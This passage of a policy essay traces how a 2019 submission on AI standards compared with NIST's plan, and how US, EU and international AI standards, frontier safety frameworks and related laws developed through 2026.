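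The submission argued that the market would undersupply safety standards, and it asked for guidance on liability and patents, subsidies for small firms and a signal about future procurement. Neither OpenAI nor the Information Technology Industry Council made that argument or any of those requests, and NIST adopted none of the requests. NIST would probably have written much the same plan without the submission. The signatories may have added some weight to popular requests, such as the one for research, but nobody can separate their contribution from that of the other respondents.

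### Traces in the text

NIST named two responses in the plan, those of the Center for Data Innovation and IEEE. It did not mention the submission or Cihon's report. Their omission is weak evidence that they had no influence, because NIST also borrowed from responses without giving credit. The Information Technology Industry Council had written of existing standards that industry could use or that could be "evolved within the new context of AI solutions". That unusual phrase appears in the draft and the final plan, with no mention of the council.

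The effects of comments on the draft can be easier to trace, because the draft can be compared with the August plan. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked NIST to credit a quotation from IEEE in a footnote and to add a missing step to its instructions for agencies. The August plan includes the footnote and a new step for agencies to identify the right level of engagement. DHS also objected that a section with "prioritizing" in its title did not prioritise anything, and NIST removed the word.

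The four groups behind the submission also commented on the draft, asking that agencies buy "safe and trustworthy" products. NIST did not adopt this request. Its August plan still referred to "standards-based products and services", which differed from the July wording by one letter.

The best evidence that NIST used the submission is in Appendix II of the plan. The signatories had listed 14 ISO and joint ISO/IEC committees whose work was related to AI, and NIST's appendix lists all 14, with one addition. Both lists are in numerical order, so the matching order isn't evidence, but the matching selection is harder to explain as a coincidence. It includes committees with only a loose connection to AI, such as those on office equipment and identification cards, and three technical committees from an ISO series whose numbers run to at least 299. Two people who drew up such a list separately would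 probably disagree about a few entries. Microsoft's much shorter list, for example, had a committee on cloud computing that is missing from both of the others.

NIST's extra committee, SC 32, works on data management. NIST's examples of that work concern formal logic and ontologies, which are structured vocabularies that computers can reason with. CUBRC, a research organisation, had sent NIST several responses about ontologies. Perhaps NIST started with the signatories' list and added an entry someone else had suggested.

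A shared source could also explain the overlap. The whole list, including SC 32, was already in the July draft, where NIST credited the appendix's examples to respondents and federal agencies in general. The responses from OpenAI and the Information Technology Industry Council contain no comparable list, but those are only two of 97. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in SC 42 and runs its secretariat, would have known the related committees well. ANSI (2019) invited its members to contribute to a response by May 20, and NIST logged that response on the same day as the submission. An American technical committee on AI had responded a week earlier. NIST's staff could also have compiled the list themselves, and the signatories might have copied theirs from an older document.

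The submission and the plan also name the same three focus groups at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. This adds little evidence that the plan drew on the submission, since Microsoft also named two of them.

It therefore seems plausible, though far from certain, that NIST copied from the submission. If it did, its staff found the signatories' appendix useful as a list of committees. That would not show that they accepted any of the recommendations, since none depended on the list.

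## What became of the recommendations from 2020 to 2026

NIST's plan had no budget or deadlines. A House committee asked for a report on what agencies were doing about the plan, due within 180 days of a December 2020 spending law. NIST delivered it in March 2022, about eight months late. By then the Center for the Governance of AI had left Oxford to become an independent non-profit. The university closed FHI in April 2024.

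### Federal work on standards

NIST's *A Report to Congress* shows the clearest progress on coordination. An interagency subcommittee created the post of AI Standards Coordinator and chose Elham Tabassi for it. She was the NIST official to whom the Center for the Governance of AI and its partners had addressed their submission. A working group of agencies followed in April 2021.

Tabassi sent agencies a questionnaire. Nearly all the agencies thought AI was relevant to their work, but NIST described their direct participation in AI standards as "minimal". Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources. Several asked for common contract language on AI. Agencies would need this language before they could make standards a condition of purchase, as the signatories had proposed. NIST also saw opportunities to teach federally funded academics about standards, but mentioned no money for them to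 attend meetings.

A defence law from January 2021 did more than the plan. In it, Congress allowed agencies to fund AI testbeds and told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out what could go wrong in a given setting), measure and manage. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, and NIST does not certify anyone. The framework covers both development and use, and NIST advised developers to safely stop both where a system presents catastrophic risks, until they can manage those risks. This advice goes well beyond the 2019 plan, but NIST does not penalise labs that ignore it.

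In July 2024, on President Joe Biden's orders, NIST issued a second standards plan, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*. It sorted topics by how ready they were for standards, as the first plan had done more loosely. NIST considered terminology, testing methods and risk management ready, but thought other topics needed more research first.

By 2024, NIST had set up an AI Safety Institute. In draft guidance that year on the misuse of advanced models, the institute asked developers to anticipate a model's dangerous capabilities before building it and to plan how to manage them. This was the closest any federal text had come to setting out a safety process for research and development.

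The institute has since changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) described as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump issued an executive order in September 2026 telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". After that order, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

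According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted days in April 2026, and the next resigned within months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear this could lead officials to alter or mute findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

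NIST has kept producing material that standards committees could use. In November 2026 it released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, intended to inform later standards (NIST, 2026). It also opened a second draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on measuring "uplift", or how much more people can do with a model than without it.

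In October, the company Scale AI had published a first benchmark for uplift in chemistry, built with CAISSI. It contains 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best reaching 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The benchmark provides a small part of the capability measurement that Cihon wanted, covering one field of science for one country's government.

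NIST also began an AI Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that the agency would grade models on data available nowhere else. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, listed the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. The signatories had requested a different testbed, meant mainly to support outside researchers' work on standards.

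### American policy towards international bodies

The US government has continued to treat international standards as a contest with China. In 2022, NIST told Congress that it would spend a year studying China's role in standards bodies over the previous decade and recommend ways to "mitigate the PRC's influence". This was under Biden, so the concern predates Trump's second term.

The Trump administration put this more bluntly in *America's AI Action Plan*, issued in July 2025, which set out to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In the plan's introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the aim of countering China in these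 bodies, but found the plan's tone towards partners somewhat antagonistic.

The United States has not left the standards committees. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced a programme for AI systems that act on their own, and its first aim includes "U.S. leadership in international standards bodies". However, President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he rejects international regulation of AI, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

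The signatories also wanted American companies to shape international standards and sell more abroad. But Cihon had hoped that rivals would learn to trust each other by working on the same texts, whereas the State Department has considered making countries choose a side. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, relayed a Reuters report of a draft letter that would exclude countries from an American-led AI coalition if they also joined China's framework. Their newspaper, the Chinese state-owned Global Times, called the idea coercive. American and Chinese experts could still meet at SC 42 if countries split into rival coalitions, but their governments would be less likely to adopt the same demanding safety standard.

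### The standards on the 2019 list

The submission's appendix listed nine AI projects at SC 42 and IEEE, with a date for each. All nine eventually produced a published text, but later than the listed dates.

| Project | Date given in 2019 | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of trustworthiness (ISO/IEC TR 24028) | August 2019 | May 2020 |
| Robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1) | August 2019 | March 2021 |
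| Bias in AI systems (ISO/IEC TR 24027) | January 2021 | November 2021 |
| Concepts and terminology (ISO/IEC 22989) | March 2021 | July 2022 |
| Framework for machine learning systems (ISO/IEC 23053) | March 2022 | June 2022 |
| Ethical concerns in system design (IEEE 7000) | December 2020 | September 2021 |
| Transparency of autonomous systems (IEEE 7001) | December 2020 | March 2022 |
| Algorithmic bias (IEEE 7003) | December 2021 | January 2025 |
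| Fail-safe design (IEEE 7009) | December 2021 | 2024 |

The median delay was 15 months. This comparison is a little harsh, because the IEEE dates marked when permission for a project would expire, and IEEE can extend that permission.

The five SC 42 texts require very little of developers. Three are technical reports, which ISO uses to inform rather than to set requirements. The other two define terms and describe the parts of a machine learning system, which makes them network standards in Cihon's sense.

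The IEEE standards are more demanding. Under IEEE 7000, engineers must identify the values of the people a system affects, turn those values into design requirements and keep a record that links the two. Under IEEE 7003, developers document where bias could enter a system and what they did about it. IEEE 7009 covers how to design and test a machine so that it fails safely.

IEEE 7001 grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. This resembles the signatories' idea of grading explanations by who could understand them, but IEEE had started the project in 2016, so the idea didn't come from them. In 2023, SC 42 published a method for using mathematical proofs to assess the robustness of neural networks, but the method doesn't set a minimum level of robustness.

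The most important newer standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation, as with ISO 14001. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses obtained certificates in 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025.

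A leading AI lab's adoption of this kind of certification is encouraging for Cihon's argument, which relied on it. But the company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, while auditors check that it has a working system for managing risk. Two labs could both pass even if one accepts dangers that the other would refuse, and a rival couldn't tell from the certificates which lab was which.

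### Safety during research and development

The signatories proposed a safety process with a checklist and tiers of risk, and AI companies have since built something close to the tiers. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Under these frontier safety frameworks, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish such frameworks.

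The EU's AI Act now supports part of this by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Its signatories must write a safety framework, define tiers of risk by what a model can do, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that decline the code must satisfy the law in some other way.

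In the United States, the pressure comes from the states. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws requiring top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). California also requires large developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards. This gives formal standards some legal weight, but a developer can comply by honestly describing a weak approach.

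| Part of the 2019 proposal | Company policy | Law | Formal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist before research begins | No common one | None | None |
| Tiers of risk | Common, but each company sets its own | Expected of those who sign the EU code | None shared by the labs |
| Precautions for each tier | Common, with much left to the company | Disclosure in three US states; risk reduction in the EU | General controls in ISO/IEC 42001 |
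| Outside checks | Some testing by outsiders | Evaluators under the EU code, with exceptions | Audits of the management system |

The empty first row concerned research most directly. Companies' frameworks mostly apply once there is a model to test. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, although developers of the most capable models must still consider risks that stem from development. California's law applies earlier in one respect, since it requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

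Companies also write their own thresholds and can revise them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. The conditions include publicly acknowledging the change, but the reasoning still follows the Prisoner's Dilemma that Cihon described. In September 2026 Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact instead of setting an enforced common standard. ABC News reported that the government has not said how it will monitor the companies.

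The labs have worked together on standards, though often outside the committees Cihon recommended. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices. It is less clear how far the newer labs take part in the national committees behind SC 42. They moved quickly where they had a commercial reason to, as with protocols for connecting AI agents to tools and software projects, which are also network standards. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave such protocols to a new foundation that anyone can join.

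In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards that complement each other, with common measurements and incident reports. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reported that the proposal covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. A leading lab is therefore asking for international standards on a kind of research, and Cihon had thought the market would not produce such standards by itself. It is only a request, and OpenAI made it the day before Trump rejected international regulation at the UN.

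### Criticism of the formal route

The EU's AI Act has been the most direct test of whether standards bodies can write rules when regulators need them. Companies that follow the EU's official standards for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver those standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, in large part because the standards were not ready.

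Writing European standards for the AI Act was harder than adopting ISO's work. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks in light of its own objectives, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people, so the European committee drafted a separate standard for quality management. The signatories had wanted international standards to come first, but the existing international standard was unsuitable for the first big law that might have used it.

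The speed of standard-setting matters more in AI than in most fields. SC 42 published its terminology in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, and then had to start amending it to cover generative AI.

Other critics object to who writes the standards. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the AI Act would leave much of the real rule-making to private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members it could identify on the European committee came from companies or consultancies. People who bear the risks therefore seem to have less say than those who would pay for precautions. This does not prove that the standards are weak, since industry experts may know the technology best.

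Defenders of the committees reply that agreement among many countries and interests takes time, and that companies and courts respect the standards because of that agreement. They also argue that general wording keeps a standard from going out of date as tests change, and that committees can put technical details in companion documents that are easier to revise. In response to concerns about industry's dominance, they say the meetings are open to others who have the time, though this helps only to the extent that those people have the funding to attend.

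CEN and CENELEC also showed that they could change their procedures. In October 2025 they agreed to let delayed AI standards skip the final vote if the first one succeeds. This saves some months but removes one of the checks that defenders of the process cite as a strength.

The EU's code of practice suggests another way to work. Independent experts led the drafting, nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, and the text was ready in under ten months, though about two months late. But the code served one jurisdiction, a law already placed obligations on the companies, and the drafters could borrow from frameworks that the labs had written. SC 42 has none of these advantages and needs agreement from Washington and Beijing, so it would probably take much longer to produce a text as specific.
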